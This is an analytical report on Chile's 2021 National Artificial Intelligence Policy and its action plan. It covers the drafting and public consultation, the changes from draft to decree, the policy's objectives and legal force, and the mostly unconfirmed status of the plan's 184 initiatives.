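# Chile's National Artificial Intelligence Policy of 2021 and its action plan

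## How the policy was drafted and who was consulted

Chile's first National Artificial Intelligence Policy (Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial) is a ten-year plan for how the country should develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia) wrote it under Minister Andrés Couve. President Sebastián Piñera's government presented it in October 2021, along with an action plan of more than 180 initiatives.

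A national AI policy, or strategy, sets out what a government wants from the technology and how it plans to achieve it, but it is not a law. Canada, China and Japan had theirs in 2017. By 2021, 32 countries had a strategy and 22 more were preparing one, according to Stanford figures cited by Andrea Rodríguez in *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia*. Rodríguez, a computer scientist at the Universidad de Concepción who advised on the Chilean policy, found that many of the strategies covered trained people, infrastructure and data, support for research and innovation, priority sectors, and some treatment of ethics and social effects. Some of the richer countries also gave costs for their plans, which ran well past hundreds of millions of dollars over four to thirteen years.

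### Why a new ministry took this on in 2019

Piñera asked for the AI policy in August 2019, while MinCiencia was still being set up. The ministry began operating on 1 October 2019, according to a notice on the Chilean news site Mediabanco. Its task was to coordinate the national research system. In the decree that approved the policy, Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the government described that system as productive but fragmented, without strategic direction and with little influence on public policy.

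In the first half of 2019, before the president's request, MinCiencia, the economy ministry and the General Secretariat of the Presidency compared the AI strategies that other countries had published. Most came from the northern hemisphere, and the officials saw a chance for Chile to join the early group. They also searched Chile's own public services and found more than 30 AI projects in design, rollout or operation. These projects were arguably the better reason for a policy, since parts of the state were taking up AI before there was any common plan for it. The consultation draft, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, gives some examples. The environmental regulator used AI to monitor compliance, and the social development ministry had built an early-warning system for children at risk of dropping out of school.

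Pressure also came from the Senate. In September 2019, its Commission on Challenges of the Future, made up of five senators led by Guido Girardi, published *Inteligencia Chile* (Senado de Chile, 2019), a report on the urgent need for a strategy. José Rodríguez, an electrical engineer at the Universidad Andrés Bello, coordinated the report's technical committee. Later that month, Cifuentes interviewed him and two professors from the Universidad de Chile, Juan Velásquez and Néstor Becerra, for the *El Mercurio* article *Tres científicos analizan la irrupción de la inteligencia artificial* (2019). The three belonged to a group that had met Piñera to press for a strategy, and they warned of a "tsunami" that Chile was far from ready to face. They later sat on the policy's expert committee.

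The Senate report's influence is hard to judge. Andrea Rodríguez listed it among the government's motives, but the finished report reached the president a month after he had commissioned the policy. It probably strengthened a decision he had already made.

The last official reason was Chile's adherence to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which ask governments to invest in research, prepare workers and keep AI transparent and accountable. The draft dated that adherence to "this year" without making clear which year it meant, and the final text omitted the phrase. It is therefore difficult to judge how much the adherence motivated the decision to act in August 2019.

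### From the president's request to the Official Gazette

In September 2019 MinCiencia convened ten experts to support the drafting, and added two academics who had led the writing of the Senate report. The ministry cited this committee of twelve from then on. Going by the posts listed in the draft, ten members were university professors. The other two were Aisén Etcheverry, who ran the state research agency ANID, and María Pérez, a data scientist at Airbnb. MinCiencia described the committee as drawn from academia, business and civil society, though the only possible representative of civil society was Alberto Cerda, a law professor who also worked for the Ford Foundation. Four of the twelve members were women.

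According to Andrea Rodríguez, a group under the ministry coordinated the work and wrote the policy, while the committee offered ideas and reviewed the proposal. The draft lists six members of MinCiencia's "Future" team as its writers and editors, with José A. Guridi as coordinator.

Alongside the experts, MinCiencia led a working group of ministries and public bodies. The later designed edition, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), lists twelve ministries, four agencies and the judiciary as members. The list omits the ministries of health, environment and women, although the policy has passages on climate and gender. MinCiencia kept contacts in other ministries for review, so these three may still have been consulted.

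The government first planned to launch the policy in April 2020. Mass protests over inequality and the cost of living broke out in October 2019, and the COVID-19 pandemic followed. According to the OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025), a database entry that Chile's own contact point supplied, these events delayed the launch until early 2021, and the extra time made broad participation possible. The dates support this account, because the regional meetings, the open call and the webinars all took place in 2020, and the original timetable had left only seven months between the first meeting of experts and the launch.

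The policy also gained a formal basis during the delay, when MinCiencia published its first general policy for science and innovation in October 2020. That document required the preparation of an AI policy and an action plan, work that had already been under way for a year. A draft was open for public consultation from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021.

The launch, planned for early 2021, was also delayed. On 24 June 2021, the Interministerial Committee for science and innovation, a standing body separate from the drafting group, heard a report on the work. It agreed to propose to the president that the policy go ahead and that the committee govern its execution. Decree 20, which approves the policy, is dated 20 September. Couve presented the policy and the action plan on 28 October at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago, where, as Semanario Local reported, he called the policy proof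 that his ministry did more than fund research. The Official Gazette published the decree on 3 December 2021, a little over two years after Piñera's request.

### How many people took part

The first stage of participation had three parts. MinCiencia published a tentative table of contents for the policy and invited anyone to contribute, and about 1,300 people took part through 70 meetings they organized themselves. The ministry then held 69 meetings across all the regions of Chile, attended by about 400 people. It also ran 15 webinars with 28 speakers, half of them women. According to Diario Oficial, 5,300 people attended the webinars.

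In the regional meetings, 39% of participants came from academia and 30% from industry, while the public sector and civil society together made up 17%. In the self-convened meetings, civil society was the largest group at 36%, followed by industry at 35% and academia at 22%. The open call seems to have been better than the ministry's own invitations at bringing in people from outside the universities.

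Official totals for participation vary. The Ministerio de Ciencia's report on the consultation, *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), gives "more than 7,000" participants, while the press text for the launch and the recitals of Decree 20 give more than 8,000. The difference comes from the webinar figure. Adding 5,300 webinar attendees to the other counts of 1,300 and 400 gives 7,000, but the main text of the designed edition puts webinar attendance at 6,600, which brings the sum to 8,300. The decree is inconsistent because it combines the higher total with the lower webinar figure, and so is the designed edition, which gives 5,300 in its summary and 6,600 a few pages later.

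No official text explains why the two webinar figures differ by 1,300, which is exactly the number of people who answered the open call. The higher figure may include those people, in which case a total above 8,000 counts them twice. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and late registrations or views of the recordings could also explain the difference. The lower total is safer to use, but it may still overstate the number of individuals, because a person who attended five webinars could be counted five times.

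The larger question is whether the total should include webinar audiences at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America* (Hernández, Canales and de Souza, 2022), a study for the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, uses a scale with seven levels of engagement. Information sharing, where people learn about a programme and their options, is near the bottom. Consultation is one level higher. People can comment, but others decide, and nobody guarantees that the comments will be taken into account. Partnership and control over decisions are at the top.

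On that scale, most webinar attendance is information sharing. MinCiencia partly acknowledged this when it described the webinars and meetings as places where people could both help build the policy and learn about AI. Audience questions can influence a drafter, and the ministry wrote that it had analysed the input from the whole process. But only the 1,300, the 400 and the 209 who later answered the consultation had a clear channel for shaping the text. Together they number about 1,900 at most, roughly a quarter of the lower headline total, and all of them took part at the scale's consultation level.

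Participants in the open call responded to a table of contents whose structure others had already chosen. Its three axes (enabling factors; development and adoption; ethics, regulation and socioeconomic effects) came from the comparison of foreign strategies. The consultation was still genuine, and some 1,900 contributors is a respectable number for a technical policy. In the draft, MinCiencia called the process unprecedented among the world's AI strategies, but it left that claim out of the final text.

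### The consultation as a survey

The consultation on the draft ran online for six weeks. Anyone could respond anonymously and without registering, as an individual or for an organisation. The form asked how far people agreed with each part of the draft and let them comment. The consultation drew 209 responses, about 86% of them from individuals.

The 209 respondents were self-selected and did not resemble the Chilean population. Men made up 71.3% and women 21.1%. About 59% had postgraduate degrees (37.8% a master's and 21.1% a doctorate). Only about three people had a technical education as their highest level, although the policy has a good deal to offer technical colleges. The Metropolitan Region around Santiago supplied 50.7% of responses but has about two-fifths of the country's population. Nobody responded from Antofagasta, Maule or O'Higgins, three of Chile's sixteen regions, though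 there had been meetings in all three during the earlier stage.

Approval was high for nearly every part of the draft. On the general objective, 47.1% strongly agreed and 40.1% agreed. MinCiencia displayed the combined 87.2% beside the figure of 209 people in the designed edition, but the percentages don't come from 209 answers. Respondents could skip sections, and the published breakdown only gives whole numbers of people on a base of 187, of whom 163 agreed or strongly agreed.

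This number is decent evidence that few of the people who cared enough to answer, most of them highly educated, thought the draft was heading in the wrong direction. If Chile's AI researchers and professionals had been hostile to the plan, their opposition would have shown up here. The number does not measure public support, and it has no margin of error, because the respondents were not a random sample.

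The statements were also easy to endorse, because respondents saw aims such as teaching AI skills in schools (93.6% in favour) without costs or competing uses for the money. MinCiencia told readers that the draft contained high-level proposals, and that specific actions and priorities would come with the final version. So the consultation did not cover the initiatives and responsible bodies in the action plan, where a policy of this kind becomes expensive or contentious.

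Another limit is that the ministry later replaced the objective that 87.2% endorsed. That objective was to empower the country to use and develop AI while encouraging debate on its ethical dilemmas and its regulatory, social and economic consequences. The objective in Decree 20 is to place Chile at the global forefront of AI, with a research and innovation ecosystem that contributes to sustainable development and quality of life. The two are compatible, but the new objective, which nobody voted on, no longer includes encouraging debate.

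The written comments were probably more useful than the percentages. MinCiencia published the detailed results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its report covers the draft objective by objective, with notes on what changed. This is more feedback than many consultations produce, but the notes are brief and describe themes, so respondents could not easily find out what happened to a particular suggestion.

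### What changed between draft and final text

The best-documented change was to the axis on enabling factors, which covers what AI cannot exist without. The draft dealt with infrastructure before talent, and its short definition of the axis omitted talent altogether. Respondents objected to putting equipment ahead of people. The Ministerio de Ciencia agreed, reasoning that trained people would let Chile supply solutions as well as consume technology. The final text puts talent first, followed by infrastructure and data, and adds an objective on training for all workers.

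The draft's talent chapter put Chile's shortage of digital professionals at about 5,000 a year, while the final text put it at about 65,000. Both attribute the figure to the same programme, Talento Digital, and neither explains the difference.

The ministry reduced the six principles to four by removing "safe AI" and "AI in society" as separate principles and spreading their content over the others. It moved data bias and public deliberation to inclusive AI, and secure systems to the principle on people's wellbeing, which also gained an explicit commitment to human rights. It extended inclusion to sexual diversity, indigenous peoples and people with disabilities. Little of substance seems to have been lost. Curiously, "safe AI" had drawn the highest share of strong agreement of the six, at 65.2%, so the approval figures evidently did not determine the edits.

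Two changes of wording matter more, and a comparison of the texts confirms both.

The first change concerns workers facing automation. Objective 3.2.2 of the draft was to provide them with "mechanisms of protection and conflict resolution" while taking care not to harm technology adoption or productivity. In the version published in the Diario Oficial, the objective is simply to provide "support", and the caveat is gone. The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the draft contained no actual mechanism for resolving conflicts and the priority actions under the objective hardly changed. Both versions call for discussion of how people and machines interact at work, and for a review of labour law that could lead to new bills.

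The second change, to the objective on regulation, removed more of the draft's substance. Objective 3.1.1 of the draft was to develop a "governance" of AI systems that would allow them to be developed, and to be used in a way that respects fundamental rights. The final objective is to promote "regulatory certainty" that allows their development while respecting fundamental rights under the constitution and the laws. The emphasis moved from overseeing AI to giving developers predictable rules, and the final version omits the word "use".

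The text below the objective also changed. The draft proposed grading AI applications by how critical they were for fundamental rights, with corresponding risk assessments and continuous monitoring. Industry would have done the grading through self-regulation, so the regime was not strict, but it was the chapter's most concrete proposal for oversight. The matching passage of the decree drops the grading and provides instead for an agile institution that would set requirements, advise the sector regulators and promote good practice. Both versions warn against over-regulation.

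Algorithmic transparency was one of five actions in the draft and became a separate objective in the final text, which calls for clear and timely information on the algorithms that public bodies use to make decisions. The update of Chile's personal-data law moved from the ethics chapter to the one on data.

It is unclear who asked for the weaker wording in the objectives on governance and worker protection. Support among respondents was 89.9% for the governance objective and 80.7% for the worker objective, so the scores gave no reason to change the first and little reason to change the second. In its notes on the consultation, the Ministry of Science mentioned saying more about AI's benefits and job creation in the worker objective, and about specific ethical dilemmas and Chile's leadership in transparency in the governance one. It didn't mention either rewording. The ministry combined the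 consultation comments with advice from experts and other ministries before finalizing the text, and the changes could have come from either of those two groups.

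## What the policy says

The legal text of the 2021 policy is the version in Decree 20, published in the Diario Oficial. The policy opens with two definitions of AI. One, from the Université de Montréal, covers computing techniques that let a machine do tasks that usually need intelligence, such as reasoning or learning. The other, from the OECD in 2019, covers computational systems that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions and recommendations or take decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The glossary repeats the OECD wording, so the policy adopts that definition.

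The 2021 policy's definition of AI dated quickly, because the content that chatbots and image generators produce fits awkwardly under predictions, recommendations or decisions. The 2024 revision, published in the official gazette as Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), uses the OECD's newer definition, which lists content among the outputs and allows for implicit objectives. The old wording mattered little, because no rule in the 2021 text depends on whether a system counts as AI.

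### Objective, horizon and principles

The policy's general objective is to put Chile at the global forefront of AI and to develop new capacities in business, universities and the state. Some early readers described the aim differently. The law firm Carey told clients in *Chile presents its first National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021) that the policy aimed to empower people to use AI and to join the debate about its consequences. The decree has nearly the same phrase, but only in a recital that quotes the general science policy of 2020.

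Over the policy's ten-year horizon, to 2031, the government wanted Chile to lead Latin America and the Caribbean in AI and to pass the OECD average on "various" AI indicators. The decree sets the OECD goal for the "medium term", while the summary in the Ministerio de Ciencia's designed edition sets it for 2031. Five of the policy's 28 objectives use the OECD average as their goal. Yet the drafters conceded that Chile had no indicators or baselines for the use and productivity of AI, and made creating them the first objective of axis 2. For much of this, Chile's distance from the OECD average therefore could not be measured in 2021. Its regional position was clearer, since the 2020 government readiness index that the drafters cited ranked it 47th in the world and second in Latin America, behind Uruguay at 42nd.

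Four principles apply across the whole policy:

- **People's wellbeing, human rights and security.** AI should improve quality of life, with unrestricted respect for human rights. Algorithms and the data that train them should be secure.
- **Sustainable development.** AI should help Chile diversify its economy, with attention to social and environmental effects.
- **Inclusive AI.** Developers should know and treat the biases in their data, and AI should not discriminate against protected groups. Children get special consideration, and regions should have their own strategies.
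- **Globalised and evolving AI.** Chile should align itself with the international principles it has signed, while following a path of its own that may differ from the northern hemisphere's.

The fourth principle pulls in two directions, and the drafters gave no rule for cases where an international standard and local needs conflict.

### The objectives of the three axes

| Axis | Area | Objectives |
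|---|---|---|
| 1. Enabling factors | Talent | Teach AI skills in schools, in technical and professional training, and to all workers; encourage specialised programmes in higher education; bring the number of people with master's degrees and doctorates in AI to the OECD average or above; match training to future needs |
| | Infrastructure | Make Chile a global hub for the southern hemisphere; guarantee good connectivity; expand storage and processing; forecast future needs |
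| | Data | Build an agenda for public-interest data, with legal certainty and clear responsibilities inside the state |
| 2. Development and adoption | Research and industry | Create productivity indicators; bring AI research to the OECD average or above; link universities and firms; develop an innovation ecosystem; bring AI's effect on growth to the OECD average or above |
| | State | Speed up modernisation through AI |
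| | Climate | Use AI to mitigate climate change and adapt to it |
| 3. Ethics, regulation and socioeconomic effects | Ethics | Build regulatory certainty; promote algorithmic transparency |
| | Work | Identify vulnerable occupations and help people move to new ones; support workers facing automation |
| | Consumers | Encourage transparent, non-discriminatory AI in online commerce |
| | Intellectual property | Keep the system up to date so that it rewards AI-based creation and innovation |
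| | Cybersecurity | Make AI a relevant part of cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
| | Gender | Bring women's participation in AI research and in industry to the OECD average or above; encourage gender equity in AI systems |

The talent chapter has more objectives than any other and covers every level of education. Technical institutes had 44% of undergraduate enrolments in 2017, so the government proposed a public-private panel to bring AI into their courses. It also wanted new certificates that would show what a person can do, since employers had stopped trusting diplomas alone for these skills. It could also build on a 2020 pilot that had directed some overseas doctoral scholarships to AI.

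The most ambitious aim in axis 1 is a southern-hemisphere hub, but the two actions under it concern connectivity. The government would speed up fibre and 5G in remote areas, and form alliances for regional projects such as a digital link between Asia and Latin America. At the time, only 57% of Chilean households had a residential internet connection. A separate objective covers computing power. Its only action is to attract investment by using Chile's natural advantages, such as its observatory sites and access to Antarctica. The policy sets no target for computing capacity.

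The government promised to push the pending reform of the personal-data law, drawing on Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, and to improve the state's own data. The policy acknowledges that public bodies used the central open-data portal only partly and sporadically.

Under Axis 2, the policy cites an official survey in which only 2.2% of Chilean companies analysed data at all. Its remedies are mostly training for executives, reviews of existing subsidies, and publicity for successful cases. The policy also says that public bodies buy systems without understanding them and apply them badly, which can do more harm than it would in a company. It proposes training officials, modernising procurement, giving incentives to buy Chilean systems, and running a regularly updated census of AI in public bodies. The census might have been one of the policy's most useful products if the government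 had carried it out, because oversight is difficult when nobody knows which systems are in use.

On climate, the government would review environmental and energy-efficiency law for AI systems and help the environmental regulator detect problems in real time. Part of the justification was an estimate that training algorithms would consume half of the world's electricity by 2030. That figure is not credible, though the concern about energy was reasonable.

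Axis 3 covers the widest range of subjects. On work, the policy cites forecasts ranging from 28% of jobs affected by the end of the 2030s to about half of all occupations at risk, and proposes better labour-market information and support for families while a worker retrains. It says consumers should know when a seller uses AI on them, why the seller processes their data and how it reached a decision about them. On intellectual property, the government mainly planned to study the rules and join international talks. It also planned to include AI in the next national policies on cybersecurity and cyberdefence, and to reduce gender gaps by promoting affirmative action, such as quotas and tie-break rules in favour of women.

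### How the policy would regulate AI

The policy does not regulate AI itself. Under the objective on regulatory certainty, the government promised to review existing rules that protect fundamental rights and decide which to repeal or update. It also promised to take part in international discussions and to design an "agile" institution, which replaced the draft's plan to grade applications by criticality.

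Besides setting requirements and advising regulators, this institution would write good-practice guides from pilot projects, look for incentives and steer research towards topics such as bias. The policy does not name the institution, place it in a ministry or give it power to inspect or punish. It justifies its preference for flexibility on the grounds that statutes are rigid, would respond too slowly and could harm development. That is a fair worry about a fast-moving technology, but the policy leaves open what the institution would do about a company that ignored its guides.

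One of its tasks would be to "explore the possibility" of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules. The decree covers them in half a sentence, and its glossary misleadingly defines "sandbox" only in the software sense, as an isolated environment for running processes. The idea had more support elsewhere in government. The economy ministry's *Sandbox Regulatorio de Inteligencia Artificial en Chile* (2021), a paper from the same month as the decree, is entirely about it.

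Under the final text, the institution would promote alliances and voluntary commitments among companies, which is close to self-regulation in practice, although the text does not use that term. Where the government wanted binding rules, it looked to bills on personal data, computer crime, cybersecurity and possibly labour law. It did not propose a general AI law, and a later government sent one to Congress in 2024.

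How critical an application is still matters in two places, though the policy neither defines "critical" nor lists critical applications. Under the objective on algorithmic transparency, the government would set standards and recommendations for critical applications. The gender chapter calls for evaluating systems throughout their life cycle, with criteria that depend on how critical the application is. The government would build these evaluations into critical public-sector projects, while private companies would receive recommendations. Audits appear only in the gender chapter, as one of several things needed to prevent discrimination. The policy's most demanding oversight therefore arguably concerns gender discrimination by the state's own systems, and there is no comparable provision for a system that is inaccurate or dangerous but not discriminatory.

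The transparency objective has a narrower legal basis than its title suggests. Under the policy, public bodies should give information about their algorithms, including the data used in decisions and in training. But the policy ties this to the right of access in Law 19.628, the privacy law, which lets people see the data held about them. That could help someone whose application for a benefit had failed. It is less clear that it would help a journalist or researcher who wanted to examine the algorithm as a whole.

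### What "safety" means in the text

Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, and in the policy it nearly always means security. Under the first principle, data and algorithms should be secure, and critical algorithms that could endanger the country if compromised should be protected. The cybersecurity chapter covers attacks on networks and infrastructure, and the use of AI by both attackers and defenders.

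The policy mentions some failures and misuses of AI, including biased decisions, fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles, abusive biometric surveillance, possible military uses, and vulnerabilities that could lead AI systems to act incorrectly. These are problems of the systems that existed in 2021, and the proposed responses are mostly studies, guides and recommendations.

The policy does not treat failures or misuse of very capable systems as a separate problem. It has no provision for testing models for dangerous abilities, keeping humans in control of autonomous systems, or shutting a system down. Its nearest provision is a plan for regular foresight exercises to "contain" risky scenarios, but these appear in the chapters on talent and infrastructure, and their stated means are training and investment. The omission is understandable in a text from a year before ChatGPT, but it limits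 the policy's usefulness now. The Ministerio de Ciencia partly filled the gap in the 2024 revision, adding that humans should be able to control and oversee AI systems, and that systems should withstand unforeseen problems and tampering.

### What legal force it has

Piñera issued Decree 20 under the president's constitutional power to make decrees without a vote in Congress, and Couve countersigned it. The decree has one operative article, which approves the policy and reproduces its text.

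The policy is the official line for ministries and agencies under the president's authority, and an agency that ignored it would be departing from a presidential decision. The law that created MinCiencia requires it to help the president coordinate, implement and evaluate policies in its field, so it has a continuing duty towards this one. Few passages are definite enough to breach, because most of the promises are to "encourage" or "promote" something. The decree contains no budget, no penalty and no deadline before 2031. An outsider could check whether a few promises were kept, such as those to conduct a census of AI in public bodies and to include AI in the next cybersecurity policy.

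The Interministerial Committee's proposal to take charge of the policy appears only in a recital of the decree. Neither the decree's operative article nor the policy's text assigns that role.

The article also approves only the policy. The action plan, which gives responsible bodies and starting years, is a separate document that the decree mentions but does not reproduce. In Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, many initiatives have the status of "recommendation", meaning that the bodies meant to carry them out had not confirmed them. It would be hard to argue that the decree obliges those bodies to carry them out.

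The policy creates no duties for companies, although some of its wording suggests otherwise. According to the chapter on consumers, for example, sellers who use AI "must" take care to reduce the risks, but no authority can enforce that sentence and there is no fine for ignoring it. New obligations of this kind would generally need a statute, which is why the government promised bills. Companies remained subject to existing consumer, privacy and copyright laws, which the policy did not change.

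The policy does not bind Congress or the courts, or give citizens any new rights. A later president can change it by another decree, as Gabriel Boric's government did with Decree 12 of April 2024, which kept the policy's 2031 horizon.

The designed version of the policy uses firmer verbs than the decree in places. For example, it has "guarantee" where the decree has "promote" in the commitment to make biases in data known. The decree is the better text for holding the government to its words.

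### Labbé's argument about freedom

The fullest legal criticism among the early responses is María Francisca Labbé's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial: desafíos para la libertad* (Labbé, 2022). Labbé, a law professor at the Universidad del Desarrollo, welcomes the policy as a "first great step" but argues that it does not protect freedom of thought enough.

Labbé starts from the premise that AI means reasoning as a human being would, so people are no longer the only ones who think. She cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes people as endowed with reason and conscience. In her view, human dignity lies in these attributes, and nobody may surrender them to another person or to a machine. She argues that AI is advancing exponentially, with unknown limits, and may replace people in thinking as well as in physical and routine work. If machines think for people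 and independently of them, she says, human freedom shrinks to almost nothing. She concludes that the law and the public must keep constant control over AI, and that a country should settle certain guarantees beforehand.

The first premise is stronger than she needs. The OECD definition she quotes requires only that a system make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Her prediction that machines would take over more intellectual work doesn't depend on human-like reasoning, and it has held up well.

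The weak point in Labbé's argument is the step from being replaced by a machine to losing freedom. A person whose work a machine can do still has reason and conscience. People become less free if they stop exercising their judgement, if someone uses AI to manipulate them, or if an institution lets a system decide about them without any appeal. Labbé does not describe any of these mechanisms, so it is hard to tell which protection the policy should have included.

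The policy names dignity, privacy and freedom of expression as rights at risk, and it calls for schools to teach critical thinking about AI. It does not mention freedom of thought or give people a right to have a human review an automated decision. The closest provision to such a right covers online commerce, where the government would work with sellers towards algorithms with internal review and ways to correct unlawful decisions.

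The guarantees Labbé asks for are a weaker test of the policy. She wants equal access to a free and good-quality internet, protection of digital identity, education for digital life, and recognition that the state and AI serve the person. The policy already has objectives on connectivity and education, and its first principle puts people's wellbeing at the centre. Only digital identity is largely missing. Labbé set the priority actions aside as beyond the scope of her article, which may be why she treated as pending some things the government had at least promised. She would presumably answer that a promise is not a right, since she recommends putting these guarantees in the constitution. She is correct about that difference, but a decree could not have made them constitutional rights.

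Labbé also draws on more practical proposals that Carlos Araya published in a Chilean law and technology journal in 2020. Araya recommended guiding principles, funding for AI in areas of need, industry self-regulation, flexible rules, safety certification for some AI products, and a "safe harbour", a scheme that limits liability under set conditions. The government adopted principles and a preference for flexible rules. It left out the safe harbour and product certification, and the only certificates in the policy are for people's skills. Product certification would have let the proposed institution check a product before people relied on it, so its omission seems a more useful criticism of the policy than the general argument about freedom.

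## The action plan and what became of its initiatives

The action plan of the Ministerio de Ciencia follows the policy's three axes and 28 objectives. Each objective has one or more priority actions, 70 in all, and each priority action has a table of numbered initiatives.

Objective 1.2.2, for example, is to give Chileans good connectivity. One of its priority actions is to run connectivity projects with state subsidies. Under that action, initiative 42 adds 1,200 public Wi-Fi points around the country. The telecommunications authorities are responsible for the initiative, its status is "in execution" and its starting year is 2020.

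Each initiative in the action plan has one of four statuses. "Executed" covers work finished since 2020, and "in execution" covers work under way. "Confirmed" means the responsible body had agreed to do the work. A "recommendation" is a proposal from the drafting process that lacked this agreement.

The table has no column for cost, end date or indicator of success. No initiative starts later than 2022, although the policy runs to 2031, so the plan lists only what the government hoped to start within about fourteen months of the launch.

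The action plan also shows signs of haste. Couve announced 185 initiatives at the launch, Radio Antillanca reported, but the table lists 184. A scheme to place doctoral researchers in technology companies appears twice, as number 29, in execution, and as number 41, a recommendation in the middle of the infrastructure chapter. Initiative 167 would give MinCiencia a seat on the cybersecurity council, but its stated aim is copied from an entry two rows earlier about training IT staff. Twenty-six recommendations were listed with a 2021 start date, though only two months of the year remained, and one with a 2020 start date. The statuses are therefore best treated as approximate.

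### How much anyone had agreed to do

| Axis | Recommendation | Confirmed | In execution | Executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enabling factors | 39 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 65 |
| 2. Development and adoption | 32 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 48 |
| 3. Ethics, regulation and socioeconomic effects | 38 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 71 |
| All | 109 | 36 | 37 | 2 | 184 |

María Paz Hermosilla, a member of the policy's expert committee, showed the same totals in a presentation in November 2021. Of the 185 initiatives announced at the launch, 59% were recommendations, and only the other 75 had been agreed to, begun or finished.

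Even the two executed initiatives are modest. One is a public-private panel on AI in technical education, which met in 2020. The other is the inclusion of AI profiles in the training programme Talento Digital, though according to the initiative's description, the programme "will evaluate" including them.

MinCiencia, which wrote the plan, is the only body responsible for 14 of the recommendations, so in these cases the ministry had not confirmed its own proposals. One of them is initiative 119, the new institution for responsible AI, which was central to the policy's approach to regulation. The ministry may not have wanted to commit the next government, since Piñera's term would end in March 2022. It may also have lacked the money, or the drafters may have used the label "recommendation" loosely.

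Axis 3 has 31 of the 36 confirmed initiatives, so its commitments seem the firmest. But nine of the 31 belong to the industrial property institute (INAPI) and ten to the culture ministry. Both bodies confirmed every initiative assigned to them in the plan's intellectual property chapter, and much of this was close to their ordinary work. INAPI would follow international consultations on AI and count patented AI inventions, while the culture ministry would fill its heritage databases.

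The subjects that affect more people fared worse. Recommendations made up 12 of the 13 initiatives on work, 14 of the 15 on gender, and 9 of the 10 on AI in schools. The exception on work was a retraining system with funding from the Inter-American Development Bank.

The women's ministry is listed as a responsible body for nine initiatives but had confirmed none of them. Its absence from the working group of ministries that helped draft the policy may partly explain this. Absence alone can't explain it, because the labour and education ministries were both in the group and committed to very little. The confirmations probably reflect which bodies went through the plan row by row more than what the government considered urgent.

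### Programmes that were already running

Of the 37 initiatives in execution, 12 had started in 2019 or 2020, before the policy was final. The largest were telecommunications projects. The government was awarding 5G concessions through four tenders, and the national fibre project was to lay about 9,000 kilometres of cable through 186 municipalities. By the launch, the government had awarded five of that project's six zones. Another programme was improving the internet connections of nearly 10,000 schools.

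Of the 24 initiatives in execution under axis 1, 21 do not mention AI in their name or aim. These include an e-commerce course for small firms and a Python programming course. Networks and data projects arguably belong on the list, since AI depends on them and the axis is about such conditions. But the telecommunications authorities would have built the fibre network without an AI policy, so its completion is not evidence that the policy worked.

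A few of the projects under way were specific to AI. The environmental regulator was building automated monitoring, and the energy commission was working with the Universidad de Chile on a system to estimate the stability of the electricity grid in real time. Both projects also came from the agencies' own needs.

The same problem affects the government's later account of its results. In the 2024 revision, the Ministerio de Ciencia named seven things that Chile had put in place since 2021:

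- the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA)
- a research group called Futures of Artificial Intelligence Research
- doctoral grants directed to AI
- 5G networks
- the first doctoral programme in AI in Chile and Latin America
- the Ethical Algorithms project
- a ministerial circular on the use of AI in the state

Three of these (the grants, 5G and Ethical Algorithms) match initiatives that were already under way in October 2021. Neither CENIA nor the doctoral programme is among the 184 initiatives. The research group resembles a recommendation for a publicly funded AI institute. The circular resembles a presidential instruction that the plan mentions as one possible way to encourage ethical use.

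The list is incomplete, since it ends with "among other measures". Still, none of the measures it names clearly began as a new commitment in the plan, though a ministry choosing its best examples might have been expected to include one. The policy may have helped in ways the table doesn't show, for example by making AI easier to fund.

### Targets that nobody could check

Five objectives were for Chile to reach the OECD average. Checking this requires choosing an indicator, measuring the starting point and repeating the measurement, which initiatives 66 to 68 were meant to cover for research. In initiative 66, MinCiencia would compare international practice, choose indicators of scientific productivity and establish a baseline. It would then set targets for 2030 and monitor progress. All three initiatives were recommendations, and MinCiencia was solely responsible for them.

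The other objectives had much the same status. Counting how many AI specialists were available and how many were needed was a recommendation, as was setting baselines for women's participation in AI research and in industry.

Objective 2.5, which concerns AI's effect on economic growth, is the hardest target to test. Testing it would require estimating that effect for Chile and the other OECD countries by the same method. The closest initiatives in the plan, both in execution, were to add questions on AI to the national survey of technology in companies and then improve those questions. The survey could measure how many firms use AI, but not how much growth AI brings.

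Most of the plan's figures, such as kilometres of fibre or internet speed per pupil, come from existing connectivity programmes. Hardly any of the AI-specific initiatives have a number that an outsider could check.

Initiative 58 was to develop a data strategy for the state. That strategy now exists and has its own action plan, Gobierno Digital's *Plan de Acción de la Estrategia de Datos del Estado*, with a table that gives estimated end dates as well as status. The finance ministry, for example, had until the last quarter of 2024 to write a circular on the ethical use of AI in the public sector, and the table marks it as done. Adding end dates to the 2021 plan would have been a small change, but without them nobody can tell whether an initiative is late.

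### The data protection law

Because the action plan set no deadlines, individual outcomes are the better evidence of its effect. No one can know what would have happened without the plan, so the most useful clues are when the work began, who paid for it and whether the result matches the stated aim.

Initiative 50 was meant to speed up the personal-data bill and offer recommendations for the debate. It only recommended giving the bill "immediate discussion", the fastest procedure in Congress, although the presidency was one of the bodies responsible for the initiative.

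Michelle Bachelet's government sent the data protection bill to the Senate before Piñera took office in 2018, with the Presidencia de la República's message *Regula la protección y el tratamiento de los datos personales*. The bill was still in its first stage when the plan came out. Congress approved it only in 2024, under Boric, and the Senate sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal on 3 September. The tribunal ruled on it in *Sentencia Rol N° 15.733-24-CPR* (2024), and the Diario Oficial published it on 13 December as *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024).

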